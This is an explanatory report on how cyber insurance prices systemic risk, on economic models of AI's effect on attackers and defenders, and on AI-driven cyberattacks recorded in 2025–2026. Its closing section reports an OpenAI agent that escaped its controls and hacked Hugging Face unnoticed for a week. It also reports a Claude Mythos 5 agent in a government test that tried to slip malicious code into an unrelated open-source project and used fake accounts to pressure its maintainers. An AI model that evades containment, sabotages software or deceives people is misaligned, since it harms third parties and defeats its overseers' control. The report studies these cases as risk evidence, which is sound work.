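An insurer that covers only a small part of a catastrophe's cost can charge little without mispricing the risk. The NAIC cites a joint study by two international bodies that work with financial supervisors, which found that insurance covers only about 1% of global economic losses from cyber incidents. This figure is plausible. If insurers worldwide had the American loss ratio, they would pay about $8.7 billion in claims on $16.4 billion of premiums, just under 1% of the $1 trillion that Jamilov and colleagues estimate.

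Many companies have no cyber insurance. Swiss Re estimates that it covers 60–70% of large corporations, 40–50% of mid-sized firms, 10–20% of small and medium-sized ones and 5–10% of the very smallest. Cost may not be the main obstacle, since small firms have hardly responded to four years of falling prices. Claims Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026) suggests that some of them misunderstand what the policies offer. With so many firms uninsured, insurers' records cover few trailing-edge organisations, and premiums can't influence firms without a policy.

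Companies that do buy insurance often have limits well below their worst possible loss. The average limit is about $120 million for large American corporations and about $90 million for large European ones. In Swiss Re's database, about ten losses a year exceeded $120 million over the past five years. Swiss Re, which would gain business if companies raised their limits, thinks some may need to double them.

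Cyberwrite, a company that sells risk models to insurers, compared 26 well-documented incidents with American claims data. The losses were up to 140 times the amount that only 2.5% of claims exceed, according to Hinton (2026) in *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims*. For large companies, that amount is $22 million. Well-documented incidents tend to be exceptionally bad, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often companies are underinsured. It does illustrate how much of an extreme loss insurers can ignore because they don't cover it.

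Policy limits also cap how much an insurer can lose on any one company. If a company has a $120 million limit, its insurer pays the same whether the company loses $200 million or $2 billion. An insurer's extreme losses come mainly from many policies paying out together. It therefore has little reason to charge more for the risk of losses above a policy's limit, even if they would ruin the policyholder or its customers.

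War exclusions also remove some of the most extreme losses from coverage. Insurers have long refused to cover war because it can damage almost everything they insure at the same time. Disputes over NotPetya, which several governments attributed to the Russian military, tested whether these exclusions applied to cyberattacks. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, and its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. New Jersey courts sided with Merck in 2022 and 2023, reasoning that the exclusion was about traditional military action, and the parties settled in early 2024.

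Insurers responded by rewriting their policies. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies in its market to exclude losses from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. This makes it easier for insurers to offer cheap cover for everything else, but it leaves companies uninsured against some of the worst events, and they may not know which ones until long afterwards. Governments can take months to identify an attacker, if they ever do, and malicious software may spread to unintended victims.

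Merck's claim, made under a property policy, also shows why cyber exclusions matter in policies other than cyber insurance. Insurers call this kind of exposure "silent cyber" because the policy neither clearly includes nor excludes cyber attacks. An insurer can't have charged for cover it didn't know it had sold. According to Recamara's article, silent exposure is growing again in property and casualty insurance.

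Falling prices are therefore weak evidence that the danger has fallen, and only slightly better evidence that insurers have misjudged it. A company's premium reflects its own insured losses up to a limit, with some allowance for claims that others can bring against it. It could be accurate for those losses and claims and still leave out nearly all the harm a systemic event would do to society.

### Catastrophe models and catastrophe bonds

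Insurers estimate rare losses with catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible years. Hurricane models combine long weather records with engineering data about buildings. People building cyber models have to assume which product fails, how many companies use it, how long they need to recover and what attackers will do next. Hardly any of these assumptions come from observed cyber catastrophes, because there have been so few.

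Small changes in these assumptions can change the price sharply. If the chance of the shared failure in the example is 0.4% a year instead of 1%, the 1-in-200 loss drops from about $310 million to about $21 million, because the failure is now rarer than 1 in 200. The average premium before expenses falls from $36,800 to about $12,000. Yet it would be very hard to tell the two rates apart using a record as short as Johansmeyer's. The change would be less abrupt in practice because real catastrophes vary in size. But under a 1-in-200 standard, an insurer has no reason to treat a 1-in-300-year event that would bankrupt it differently from one it could survive.

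Across the whole market, the charge for catastrophes might be modest. Henderson and colleagues estimated that an event costing $100 billion to $250 billion happens about once in 206 years. If insurance covered a tenth of that loss, insurers would pay $10 billion to $25 billion, or about 7 to 18 months of premiums. The expected cost is only about $50 million to $120 million a year, but holding enough capital to pay the claims would cost another $0.8 billion to $2 billion a year at 8%. Together, these costs equal 5–13% of premiums. If insurance covered half of the loss, they would equal 26–65%.

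So the right charge depends at least as much on how much of a catastrophe insurers have agreed to cover as on how likely the catastrophe is. Insurers control how much they cover but have poor evidence on the likelihood, which helps explain why they rely so heavily on limits and exclusions. The estimate may also be too low if specialist help runs short in a very large event. Claims Journal reported that some response firms were already turning victims away in October.

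Catastrophe bonds come closer to providing a market price for rare events. An insurer sells the bond to investors, who earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined catastrophe happens. Hannover Re's Cumulus Re bond, for example, pays out after major cloud outages. It is parametric, meaning the payment depends on a measurement agreed in advance, such as the length of an outage, so the insurer doesn't have to add up its claims first.

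In principle, investors who believed a catastrophe had become much more likely would demand more interest, but a high rate can also have other causes. Suppose a bond pays 10% a year above the safe rate and the insurer's model estimates an expected loss of 2%. Investors may think the expected loss is really five times that, or they may accept the estimate but want a higher return for a risk they find hard to judge. They may also want compensation for having their money tied up, since claims can take a long time to develop after an incident.

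The market is also tiny. Insurers have issued cyber catastrophe bonds since 2023, but these bonds make up 1.3% of the outstanding catastrophe bond market. By mid-July 2026, S&P Global Ratings had counted only one new issue that year, a $35 million renewal of Cumulus Re. (The NAIC's figure of more than $1.3 billion for 2025 is hard to reconcile with the "subdued" issuance that S&P describes for that year.) S&P blames the low issuance more on cheap reinsurance than on reluctant investors, because an insurer that can pass on its risk cheaply has little need for a bond. If reinsurers are charging too little, their low prices also lead to fewer bonds, and so to less independent evidence of what the risk is worth.

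### Whether governments should pay for the worst losses

The US government has had a backstop for terrorism insurance since 2002, under which it pays 80% of insurers' losses above a certain amount. In its 2023 national cybersecurity strategy, it promised to explore a similar scheme for cyber insurance.

The main argument for a backstop is that private capital for very rare losses costs far more than those losses do on average. Suppose the government covers everything above $100 million in the example. The insurer's expected loss falls from $13 million to $10.9 million, and the capital it needs falls from $297 million to about $89 million. The average premium before expenses drops from $36,800 to about $18,000. Taxpayers' expected loss is only $2.1 million a year, or $2,100 a policy. A government can borrow after a disaster instead of holding capital in advance, so it may be able to afford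 cover that is too expensive for private insurers. Taxpayers still bear risk, though, and the saving is overstated if the government doesn't charge for it.

The main objection to a backstop is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Ordinary insurance has this problem too, and insurers limit it by requiring good security, leaving the policyholder to pay the first part of each loss and charging less to companies with better defences. A backstop can remove the insurer's reason to do these things. Suppose one of the 300 exposed policyholders adds a second cloud provider, so the shared failure would no longer affect it. Without a backstop, this saves the insurer about $89,000 a year in expected claims and capital, so it can offer a large discount. With the backstop, the failure costs the insurer $100 million whether it hits 300 policyholders or 299, so the insurer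 saves nothing and has no reason to offer a discount.

A better design would keep part of that incentive. If the insurer had to pay a fifth of the losses above $100 million, as under the American terrorism scheme, the second provider would save the insurer about $18,000 a year. The government could also charge insurers for the guarantee, and charge more for policies whose holders depend on the most widely used suppliers. It would then need the information about shared dependence that insurers lack, but a government can require companies to disclose it.

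Present conditions weaken the case for introducing a backstop soon. Insurers are competing to sell cover, reinsurance is cheap and most small firms don't buy insurance at 2026 prices. A backstop would make large policies cheaper for companies that mostly have insurance already, and would do nothing for the uninsured. The case would be stronger if insurers withdrew after a large loss, as they might in S&P Global Ratings' less likely scenario.

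Waiting also has a drawback, because a government may rescue important companies even if it has not promised to, as Britain did with its loan guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover. Companies that expect a rescue already have less reason to prepare, and they pay nothing for that protection. Baksy and Caratelli's case against bailouts applies to improvised rescues at least as much as to a formal scheme. A backstop with fees and security requirements could therefore reduce moral hazard if the realistic alternative is a free rescue, but it would probably increase moral hazard if governments could credibly refuse to rescue anyone.

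## How AI changes the cost of attack and defence: tests and models

Loss records and insurance prices mostly reflect a period when a serious attack took skilled people days or weeks. AI can now do much of that work. This favours attackers because it lowers the cost of each attack, makes more organisations worth attacking and shortens the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use. AI also lowers the cost of fixing flaws, which helps only defenders, and of finding them, which helps whichever side acts first on the results.

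It is harder to judge whether AI makes attacks more or less similar. One AI system can attack thousands of organisations through the same flaw on the same day, much like a common-cause failure. But it can also adapt the attack to each victim, which makes a warning from one victim less useful to the next.

### More targets worth attacking

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many trailing-edge organisations have escaped attack mainly because skilled attackers were scarce. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Spending little on security could be a reasonable risk for such a business as long as nobody bothered to attack it.

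Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of success and costs a criminal $10,000 in skilled labour, plus $4,000 for laundering the money and the risk of prison. It is worthwhile only if the victim would pay more than $70,000. If AI does the skilled work for $50, the threshold falls to about $20,000, and many small firms become worth attacking. Laundering and the risk of prison then make up nearly all of the criminal's costs, so policing still matters. Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken policing too, at least for a while, because investigators often identify attackers by human traces such as reused code and working hours.

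In Baksy and Caratelli's model, making targets easier to find does more harm than making attacks stronger. Easier targeting can also make a company's old budget too small. Gordon and Loeb's *L* includes the chance of an attempted breach, so if attempts become five times as likely, *L* rises fivefold. In the earlier example with *S = v/(1 + z)*, even though nothing about the company has changed, the best budget then rises from $1.24 million to $4 million.

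### What the tests found

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software. By May the programme's count of serious flaws had passed 10,000. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It concluded that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

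Defenders have to find a flaw to fix it, but they seldom need to exploit it except to confirm that it is serious. Attackers can use the many flaws that other people have found and victims haven't fixed, so better exploitation helps them even if they discover nothing new. The part of the advance that Epoch AI could confirm, better exploitation, therefore probably helps attackers more than defenders.

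Newer models have since passed a harder test. Britain's AI Security Institute builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test how well AI can attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one that imitated a small, weakly defended company. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the range simulates a company that produces sensitive commercial research. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

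Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. If the model's true success rate in these conditions were below about 78%, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be less than 5%.

The conditions favoured the model, though, because it got a head start from a setup error and no security team was watching the network. A company with staff on duty might notice an intruder within five hours, but many small firms have no one monitoring their networks.

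The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with them. It is a better guide to what attackers may soon do with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer gap also applies to Mythos Preview, comparable open-weight models would have appeared between August and November 2026. Restricting a model can therefore give defenders some months to prepare, but many developers were still downloading the flawed version of Log4j four years after the flaw became public.

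### Flaws found, fixes written and fixes installed

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the maker has written a fix and users have installed it. Project Glasswing's figure of 10,000 measures only how many flaws were found. Murphy and Stone doubt that writing fixes is usually the bottleneck for defenders. They cite Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown flaws, which says makers met its deadline for fixing, normally 90 days, on 96.9% of the flaws it reported. But one team can produce only so many reports, and a few volunteers who suddenly receive hundreds of AI-generated ones may not keep up.

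Attackers can also study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Microsoft had released the fix for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, and the victims hadn't installed it. AI shortens the time users have to install a fix before attackers exploit the flaw. Murphy and Stone report that one of them used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to produce working exploits for several serious, already disclosed flaws within hours.

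Suppose attackers once needed 30 days to exploit a newly fixed flaw and now need one day. These are the days on which an organisation is exposed:

| Time taken to install the fix | Attackers need 30 days | Attackers need 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 0 | 13 |
| 60 days | 30 | 59 |

An organisation that installs fixes within two weeks used to be safe from such attacks and now isn't. Discovering many flaws at once can also raise the risk to organisations that patch slowly before it lowers anyone's. A flaw that only defenders know about is no more dangerous than it was before they found it, unless the information leaks. But once the maker publishes a fix, everyone who hasn't installed it becomes easier to attack.

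The National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a British government blog post, warns that AI progress changes the risk calculation for all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the centre wants them to expose less of their systems to the internet and to patch within hours. Most British businesses had no policy of patching even within two weeks. But organisations that install updates within hours have less time to notice a faulty one. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 was harmful partly because so many computers received it at about the same time.

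### Why slow organisations may gain little from AI defence

AI can help defenders keep a list of their systems, spot suspicious activity and check new code. Murphy and Stone think trailing-edge organisations will be slow to benefit. Every company's network is different, so a monitoring tool takes work to install and money to run. Updating an old system can interrupt the business that depends on it. In August 2025, they also noted that AI was worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this obstacle has probably shrunk more than the organisational ones.

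Their main example is Equifax. In March 2017 the makers of a free software component announced a serious flaw in it. Equifax's staff patched most systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before the company noticed 76 days later. A tool that listed every system automatically might well have found the forgotten application. But auditors had told Equifax years earlier to keep a complete inventory and automate its patching, and it hadn't done so. Better detection does little for an organisation that doesn't act on the problems it knows about.

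Some benefits will reach slow organisations through their suppliers, if the suppliers are quick. Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in a widely used encryption library, had a simple fix. But people whose firewalls or industrial controls contained the library had to wait weeks for the manufacturers to pass the fix on, and those whose manufacturer had gone out of business never received it.

Murphy and Stone also warn against waiting for an attack before spending. If attacks rise sharply across the economy, many organisations will try to hire the same scarce specialists at once. Response firms turned victims away in October 2026, which suggests that such a shortage can happen, at least for emergency help. Even after hiring, improving security takes time, as Equifax had spent two years on a modernisation plan before its breach and had not finished it.

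The shortage weakens the case for waiting in Gordon and colleagues' example of the security consultants. Waiting a month was worth $600,000 and hiring at once $440,000, assuming the consultants would still be available at the same fee. Hiring at once would be worth more if their fee rose by more than 32% in that month, or if there were more than about a 27% chance that none would be free.

AI could ease the shortage of specialists by doing some of their work. It will help least where nobody has the authority to let it change a system the business depends on.

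### When shared warnings decide the contest

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models one attacker and one defender who both invest in AI. The probability of a breach is:

*q<sub>0</sub>h / [q<sub>0</sub>h + (1 − q<sub>0</sub>)(1 + δds)]*

Here *q<sub>0</sub>* is the probability before either side uses AI, *h* is how much AI strengthens the attack, *d* is the defender's investment in AI, *s* is the quality of its warning signals and *δ* is the effectiveness of each unit of defence. The attacker's AI raises *h*, and it also lowers *δ*, because the attacker looks for ways round whatever the defender has installed. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount.

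Suppose *q<sub>0</sub>* is 20% and the defender's investment makes *δds* equal to 4. If the attacker doesn't use AI, the probability of a breach is 4.8%. It rises to 9.1% if AI doubles the strength of the attack, and to 14.3% if AI also halves the effectiveness of the defence. The defender can use AI to attack its own network and repair what it finds. This only reduces the discount on its defence, because an attacker can use a weakness at once, whereas a defender has to fix it without breaking anything else.

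Bono's main result concerns a defender with many systems to protect. The arms race ratio compares how much one more unit of attacking AI raises the probability of a breach with how much one more unit of defensive AI lowers it. Below 1, the defender's investment is more effective. Before either side has invested, the ratio is:

*αN / (δ<sub>0</sub>s[1 + γ(N − 1)])*

Here *α* is the initial effectiveness of attacking AI, *δ<sub>0</sub>* is that of defensive AI, and *N* is the number of systems. The share of a warning's value that carries over from one system to another is *γ*. If the ratio is 0.5 for a single system, it changes as follows:

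| Systems to defend | No sharing of warnings | 20% carries over | 50% carries over | Everything carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.4 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Without sharing, the defender loses its advantage as its network grows. Even modest sharing restores much of that advantage, and with full sharing the number of systems does not affect it.

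The formula assumes that the defender can process a fixed number of warnings, divided among all its systems, which suits a team of people reading alerts. Bono also considers automated processing whose capacity grows with the network, and the ratio then stays at 0.5 or lower even without sharing. Sharing could therefore matter less than the table suggests if AI can read alerts cheaply. Bono leaves out the cost of sharing. In an attack through a compromised supplier, shared warnings can't stop the initial spread, but they can help victims detect what the attacker does next.

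Bono argues that companies will spend too much on private defences, which partly push attackers towards other companies, and too little on warnings that help everyone. The claim about private defences follows the reasoning of Acemoglu and colleagues. Bono doesn't derive either claim from the model, which has only one defender.

Under Bono's conditions, a defender that invests late ends up with the same risk as one that invests early, but suffers more breaches in the meantime. This is reassuring only for late investors that can survive those breaches.

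### When a firm's own AI adds to the risk

A company can also increase its risk by using AI. An AI agent with access to customer records and payments can do more useful work than one without, and more damage if an attacker takes control of it. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on securing it. When the risk is large enough to justify any such spending, the best level of deployment is:

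*θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)*

Here *θ* is the AI's capability, *μ* is how well the organisation can make use of it, and *λ* is how costly a breach would be. Choi's illustration for healthcare sets *μ* and *λ* to 2. With those values, when capability rises from 1 to 2, each unit of deployment brings 1 more in value but costs 1.17 more in security spending and expected losses. The best level of deployment therefore falls from 1.17 to 1. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. It ends when capability rises above *λ*, and it never arises if *λ* is 1 or less.

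The paradox depends on firms giving more capable AI broader access because their internal controls haven't kept up. If each agent can reach only what its task requires, firms use AI more as it improves. Choi cites a survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more access than the agents needed, but acknowledges that the survey doesn't show whether access grows with capability.

The firm uses too much AI because it ignores the harm a breach does to others. If a breach in the example with capability 2 would cost outsiders half as much as it costs the firm, the best deployment for society is about 0.1, while the firm still chooses 1. The numbers are illustrative, but a company can evidently impose too much risk on others through its choice of technology, even if its security budget looks generous. Defensive agents pose a similar problem because they need wide access to inspect and repair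 systems. Organisations with weak internal controls may have good reason to be cautious about these agents, even if no other tools could help them more.

### Why connected firms still do too little

Companies that build their AI agents on the same model also share its flaws. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) shows that this can attract attackers. Suppose an attacker could gain $10 million from attacking a single institution, or $1 million from each institution that uses a shared model, but attacking the model costs $40 million more. The shared model is the better target once more than 50 institutions use it. If AI halves the extra cost, the threshold falls to 30. Using the same AI for defence creates the same dependence, because the other monitoring systems will probably miss whatever one misses.

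Their underinvestment theorem covers institutions through which an attack can spread. Each institution decides what share of its dangerous weaknesses to remove in advance, for instance by not letting an AI agent make payments. Removing a larger share costs increasingly more. Nagaraj and Lee compare what institution *i* chooses with what would be best for all of them:

*private choice = kM<sub>i</sub>*

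*social optimum = kz<sub>i</sub>*

*k* is the expected loss from direct attacks on an unprotected institution, divided by a measure of the cost of prevention. *M<sub>i</sub>* counts the institution itself and the routes by which an attack starting there could return to it. *z<sub>i</sub>* also counts the routes to everyone else. Routes with more steps count for less. The shortfall is therefore proportional to how much harm the institution can pass on.

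Suppose a supplier is connected to four banks, each connection counts for 0.5, and nothing can spread back to the supplier or between the banks. Then *M* is 1 for all five firms, and *z* is 1 for each bank but 3 for the supplier. If *k* is 0.1, every firm removes 10% of its weaknesses. That is the right amount for the banks, but the supplier should remove 30%. If AI doubles the number of attacks, *k* doubles, and the supplier removes 20% when it should remove 60%. Its shortfall doubles from 20 to 40 percentage points, even though it is doing twice as much as before.

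Nagaraj and Lee point out that each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do, so better coordination wouldn't help. They add up the losses from every route instead of assuming that a firm can lose only once, so Kunreuther and Heal's trap doesn't arise.

The theorem isn't specific to AI and would hold for any attack that spreads in this way. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, call the paper preliminary and its numbers illustrative. The paper makes the externality argument more precise, but measuring the shortfall would require a map of who can harm whom, which regulators mostly don't have.

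### Whether defenders win in the long run

The best argument that defenders will eventually win is that a given piece of software contains a limited number of flaws. Murphy and Stone attribute it to Garfinkel and Dafoe, who argued in 2019 that extra effort on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find the same share of them, independently of each other. Attackers can use the flaws that they have found and the organisation hasn't fixed:

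| Share each side finds | Usable flaws if the organisation installs every fix | Usable flaws if it installs half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

As AI improves, an organisation that installs every fix faces more danger for a while, then becomes safer than before. The danger keeps growing for an organisation that installs only half the fixes. The table understates the danger to organisations that install fixes slowly, because it leaves out the help that published fixes give attackers.

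It also assumes that the program doesn't change. Real software gains new features and new flaws, and AI lets companies write much more code. Murphy and Stone expect AI to reduce the number of flaws per line of code, but take no position on whether the total will fall. Defenders have a lasting advantage in choosing what to run. They can check code before using it, remove systems they don't need and watch their whole network for intruders, who eventually have to do something noticeable.

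To benefit, a slow organisation mainly needs to be able to act on what AI finds. Murphy and Stone recommend giving one senior person the authority to approve security changes, and to override other priorities when the risk is serious. They also recommend that organisations keep a complete list of their systems, measure how long fixes take to reach every machine and consider suppliers' security records before buying. None of this requires advanced AI, and much of it was on the list that Equifax's auditors drew up years before the breach.

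An organisation that can't install fixes quickly may do better to rent software from a cloud provider that installs them itself. This removes much of the delay, but it also increases the number of firms that would fail together if the provider failed.

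## AI-driven attacks on record in 2025 and 2026

Tests show what AI can do to a simulated company, but it is harder to establish how attackers have used it, because victims often can't tell which tools an intruder used. Several attacks since late 2025 were clearly AI-driven, meaning that AI did a substantial part of the work. But nobody has shown that the most costly theft of 2026 was one of them.

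### From espionage to an escaped agent

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made only a handful of important decisions. Few of the attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

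If skilled people's time limits how many organisations a group can attack, a group that leaves 80–90% of the work to AI can attack five to ten times as many. Anthropic could see how the attackers used its model, so its account is better evidence than a victim's guess. However, it published few technical details that outsiders could check.

A later case also suggests that AI saves attackers labour. One person working with AI breached nine Mexican government agencies, according to The Daily Upside's *Act Now or Pay Later*. Researchers at Gambit Security said this would normally have taken a team.

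OpenAI has acknowledged that in July 2026 one of its AI agents escaped its controls and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and that the activity went unnoticed for a week. No criminal or spy directed the agent. AI's part in the attack is unusually certain because the agent's own developer admitted it. The case is little evidence of how criminals use AI, but it is a clear example of an externality, because OpenAI decided how tightly to contain its agent and another company suffered the break-in. The damage evidently wasn't ruinous, since Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion the following month.

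That month, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, another agent, running Claude Mythos 5, tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated free software project, then used fake accounts to pressure the maintainers to accept it. They refused, and the institute said the incident did no real-world harm (Lake, 2026, *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*). If they had accepted it, everyone who installed the project's next version might have received the code.

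First accounts of such incidents can be wrong. Anthropic initially said that another Claude model had bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. State officials later said that Anthropic had confirmed there was no bypass and that the model had used a public website.

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 organisations published an open letter on AI-driven attacks. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* lists Anthropic and Google among the signatories. Visa, Citi and Hugging Face also signed. The signatories asked every organisation to treat the threat as more urgent than anything except critical operations, and asked governments to give hospitals and water utilities access to defensive technology.

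Signing the letter required little of its signatories, some of whom sell AI or security products. The letter also gave no date, so almost any later wave of attacks would have seemed to confirm it. But it left little time to prepare. European governments were taking websites offline within eight weeks, before many companies could have approved and finished a new security project.

### The PHP flaws and the Binance theft

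Security specialists call October 2026 "Black October", after a series of breaches that many of them blamed on AI. The month's most widespread alarm began when security researchers used AI to find two old flaws in PHP. In response, governments in Europe took websites offline on 21 October.

At that point CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had not seen anyone exploit the flaws. Five days later it added them to its list of flaws that attackers were using and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix them. AI helped to find the flaws, but we can't tell from CISA's listing whether attackers used AI to exploit them.

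The researchers' discovery therefore caused disruption before any known attack. Governments lost the use of their websites, and everyone who ran PHP had urgent work to do. Keeping the flaws secret would have been safe only while nobody else used AI to look for them.

The month's largest loss came on 29 October, when hackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 20 minutes. Cimpanu (2026), in *Game devs are being extorted with AI game-cloning threats*, calls it the biggest cryptocurrency theft ever. The FBI links it to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that specialises in such thefts. Binance froze almost half of the money. The rest, more than $3 billion, exceeds Johansmeyer's estimate for any of the four catastrophes of 2023 and 2024, though the theft isn't a catastrophe by his definition because it hit only one company.

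Early evidence suggests that the thieves got in through an employee's laptop, and Cimpanu doesn't attribute any part of the theft to AI. The speed of the theft isn't evidence of AI either, since ordinary software can move cryptocurrency in seconds. Counting the theft as an AI-driven attack could therefore overstate the cost of such attacks by billions of dollars. It is still a striking example of a heavy tail, because it cost about a third as much as the Cyentia Institute's 103 largest incidents of 2015–2019 combined.

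Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported that an intruder had used AI agents to enter its internal network. It found no evidence that the intruder had reached customer details or data from its investigations. In another incident, the attacker used AI only as a lure, publishing a malicious version of a Claude Code add-on for programmers and gaining access to about 5,000 systems. This common-cause failure could have happened with any popular add-on.

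### Breaches of governments

AI's role is best documented in the attack that the European Commission detected on 22 October. *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that a spokesman called it "AI-generated", though the attacker was unknown. The EU's security team reportedly identified the tool as ARTEX, a free AI hacking program. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) adds that the FBI had warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

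The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The Commission caused part of the disruption by taking services offline as a precaution. It found no evidence that the attackers had stolen data about its staff in general, and knew of no ransom demand.

On 25 November, Canada's foreign ministry learned of a breach in its online system for export permits. The intruders compromised about 125,000 documents and affected about 4,600 people and organisations, according to Caruso-Moro and Niari (2026) in *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack*. Exporters can't get these permits from another ministry with better security, so they had little influence over a risk they partly bore. In Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026), the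 minister said the attackers appeared to have used AI-enabled tools, but gave no evidence.

A day later an attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attack was AI-enabled, citing the speed and nature of the activity. Downing Street said more cautiously that the speed and nature of the activity suggested AI. The government has not said which agency made the assessment, or whether AI ran the attack or only assisted human hackers (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*).

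The department took its online services down as a precaution. After six days it had restored the platform for universal credit, a benefit that millions of people use, but its online services for pensions and disability payments were still offline on 2 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). Payments continued, Jobcentres and phone lines stayed open, and the department had found no evidence of lost customer data. So far, this fits Johansmeyer's view that people can usually reverse cyber damage or work round it.

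The evidence that AI was involved is much weaker for the British and Canadian breaches than for the one at the Commission, where investigators reportedly identified a particular tool. Speed shows that an attacker automated the work, but attackers automated some of their work long before modern AI. Officials may also prefer to blame AI because doing so makes a breach look harder to prevent. The officials could still be right, since both breaches happened when British specialists were seeing many more AI-assisted attacks.

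### Counting the attacks

News coverage is a poor guide to whether attacks became more common, because journalists look harder for examples once a wave has a name. Reuters' survey of 16 firms is more useful. Many of them put the rise in October at 30% to 100%, and Claims Journal gives these results for individual firms:

| Firm | Rise in October 2026 | What the firm compared |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Fivefold | Calls from regular customers |
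| Sygnia | Threefold | Attacks, with October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than double | Incidents, with the 2026 average |
| Kroll | 72% | Incidents, with October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | About two thirds | Incidents or critical cases, with October 2025 or a similar period |
| LevelBlue | 60% | Incidents, with October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | 41% | Incidents, with October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | 27% | Incidents, with October 2025 |
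| Sophos, Huntress | None | Incidents, with October 2025 |

The median increase reported by these 12 firms is about two thirds. All of them sell security services and benefit from alarm about attacks, but two reported no increase, so self-interest probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

Calls for help can rise faster than attacks. Suppose 100 victims normally call one response firm each. If the number of victims rises to 150 and the firms are so busy that each victim has to call two, calls triple to 300 although attacks have risen by only half. Frightened companies may also call about false alarms.

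The number of attacks can rise faster than the harm they cause. Rapid7 saw more low-level intrusions but no increase in severe ones. This would make sense if AI helped more attackers get in without helping most of them do serious damage. Each incident can also take more work even when the number of incidents doesn't rise. Sophos handled the same number of incidents as a year earlier but billed 23% more hours.

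Huntress's customers are mostly smaller businesses, so its flat count is mild evidence against Murphy and Stone's prediction that AI would make many more small organisations worth attacking. The count covers only one company and one month, and it would leave out small businesses without a security provider.

Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, against 48 in the last two weeks of May. One flaw in a popular product can produce dozens of reports at once, and the October fortnight included the PHP disclosure. Chance would almost never produce such a gap if the incidents were independent, but they may not have been. Two fortnights are also too few to tell whether the rise was gradual or sudden.

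Marsh attributes the incidents to AI only loosely. Meredith Schnur, who leads its cyber practice in the United States and Canada, saw signs that attackers were using AI tools and said "we could attribute AI to a significant number" of the incidents. Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) doesn't give that number. Schnur also pointed to organisations taking longer to contain attacks.

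IBM found that 25% of data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 involved AI-enabled attacks, an increase of more than 50% on the previous 12 months. AI did not necessarily cause all of these breaches, because an attacker who used it to write one convincing email might have succeeded without it.

A rising share also doesn't necessarily mean many more breaches. If the share rose from about 17% to 25% while the number of other breaches stayed the same, the total rose by only about 11%. If attackers used AI for breaches they would have carried out anyway, the total didn't rise at all. The period IBM covered ended eight months before Black October.

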